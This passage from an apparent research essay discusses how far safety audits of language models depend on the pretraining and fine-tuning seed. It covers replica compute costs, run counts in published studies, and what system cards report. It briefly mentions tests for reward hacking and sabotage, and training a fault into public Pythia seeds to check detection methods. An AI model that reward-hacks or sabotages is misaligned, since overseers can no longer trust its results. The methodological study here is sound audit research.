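However, the cut-off comes from the same 278 runs that it separates, and another task would need its own cut-off. The reliability of a pass also depends on how common good checkpoints are. Suppose 90% of good checkpoints and 10% of the rest pass the test. If 22% of all checkpoints are good, about 72% of those that pass are good, but if only 5.4% are good, that share falls to about a third.

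The test also indicates only what a checkpoint can support when fine-tuning preserves its representation. An auditor may want to know what happens under plain fine-tuning, which most developers use and which may destroy some of that representation. The results can differ in real language models too, as with the Pythia teacher that scored 0.48 with regularization and 0.30 without it.

Of these three methods, only repeated fine-tuning has much support outside the synthetic world, and none of them gives an estimate of *P*.

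### Adding smaller replicas

A developer who can't afford to pretrain a large model more than once could pretrain several small ones with the same recipe and different seeds. The developer could then fine-tune each replica a few times to estimate *P* and *T*, collect probe scores for comparison, and test whether a treatment works on more than one checkpoint.

Each MultiBERTs pretraining run took about 1,728 TPU-hours, so the 54 checkpoints in the earlier example would take about 93,000. Fine-tuning and testing each checkpoint took another 208 GPU-hours and 8 TPU-hours, including five repeats and a search over learning rates. These BERT-Base models are tiny by current standards, but a developer cares about how much compute replicas take relative to the main model. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of text. A replica with a tenth of the weights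 and a tenth of the text therefore takes about 1% of the main model's compute, and 25 of them would add about a quarter to the compute for pretraining. At a thirtieth of each, 25 replicas would add about 3%.

An audit meant to estimate the procedure's average should spend most of its budget on additional checkpoints. If differences between checkpoints account for 73.6% of the variance, going from one fine-tuning run per checkpoint to ten reduces the variance of the estimated average by 24%, while using ten times as many checkpoints reduces it by 90%. Separating *P* from *T* still requires at least two fine-tuning runs per checkpoint.

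Researchers repeat pretraining fewer times as models grow. Yang and Park had 278 runs at 1.6 million weights, Sellam and colleagues had 25 at 110 million, and PolyPythias has ten at 410 million. *Nexus* (2026), which compares a new method of updating a model's weights with a standard one, has three runs per method at 1 billion weights and two at 3 billion. For the two 3-billion-weight runs with the new method, the standard deviation of downstream loss rounds to 0.0000. This is very weak evidence that the seed doesn't matter, because with two runs the true standard deviation could be about 32 times the estimate. The *Nexus* runs also all used the same data order, so they vary only part of what a pretraining seed sets.

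A more serious weakness of small replicas is that the pretraining share may change with model size. Among the Pythia runs, for example, loss spiked only at 410 million parameters, the largest size in the set. A small model may also not show the fault at all if the fault depends on abilities that only large models have. Replicas at two or three sizes would at least show whether the share is stable over that range. They would also need behavioral tests, since the existing examples that took the least compute, Kim and colleagues' 300-million-parameter models, were compared only on loss.

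An outside auditor usually can't make replicas without the developer's training data and code. Researchers who study model organisms or detection methods can instead use the MultiBERTs or the Pythia seeds, which are already public. Training the same fault into each of the ten Pythia seeds would take ten fine-tuning runs and no pretraining, and would show whether a detection method's results depend on the checkpoint.

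### What developers report

A commercial model's system card, which the developer publishes alongside the model, is often the main public record of its safety tests. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes tests of the model's safeguards, honesty, reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) and capability for sabotage, among others. These tests can support detailed claims about this model, but they don't show how much the results would change if Anthropic repeated fine-tuning or pretraining.

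In a later card, Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of a single new model. A fault that comes from the pretraining draw could therefore appear in both, so testing both would not be a test of two independent models.

Two cards from one company are not enough to judge current practice. A full check of the 2026 system cards and published audit guidance would be needed to tell whether any developer reports repeated pretraining or fine-tuning runs, or whether any auditor asks for them. Research papers are easier to assess because some state the number of runs. The study of artificial languages reports using one run per configuration in its main experiments because of the cost, and it repeats only the configuration that its conclusions rely on most. Satter and colleagues report fine-tuning and pretraining repeats separately. A system card could do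 the same by giving the number of pretraining runs and the number of fine-tuning runs behind each result.
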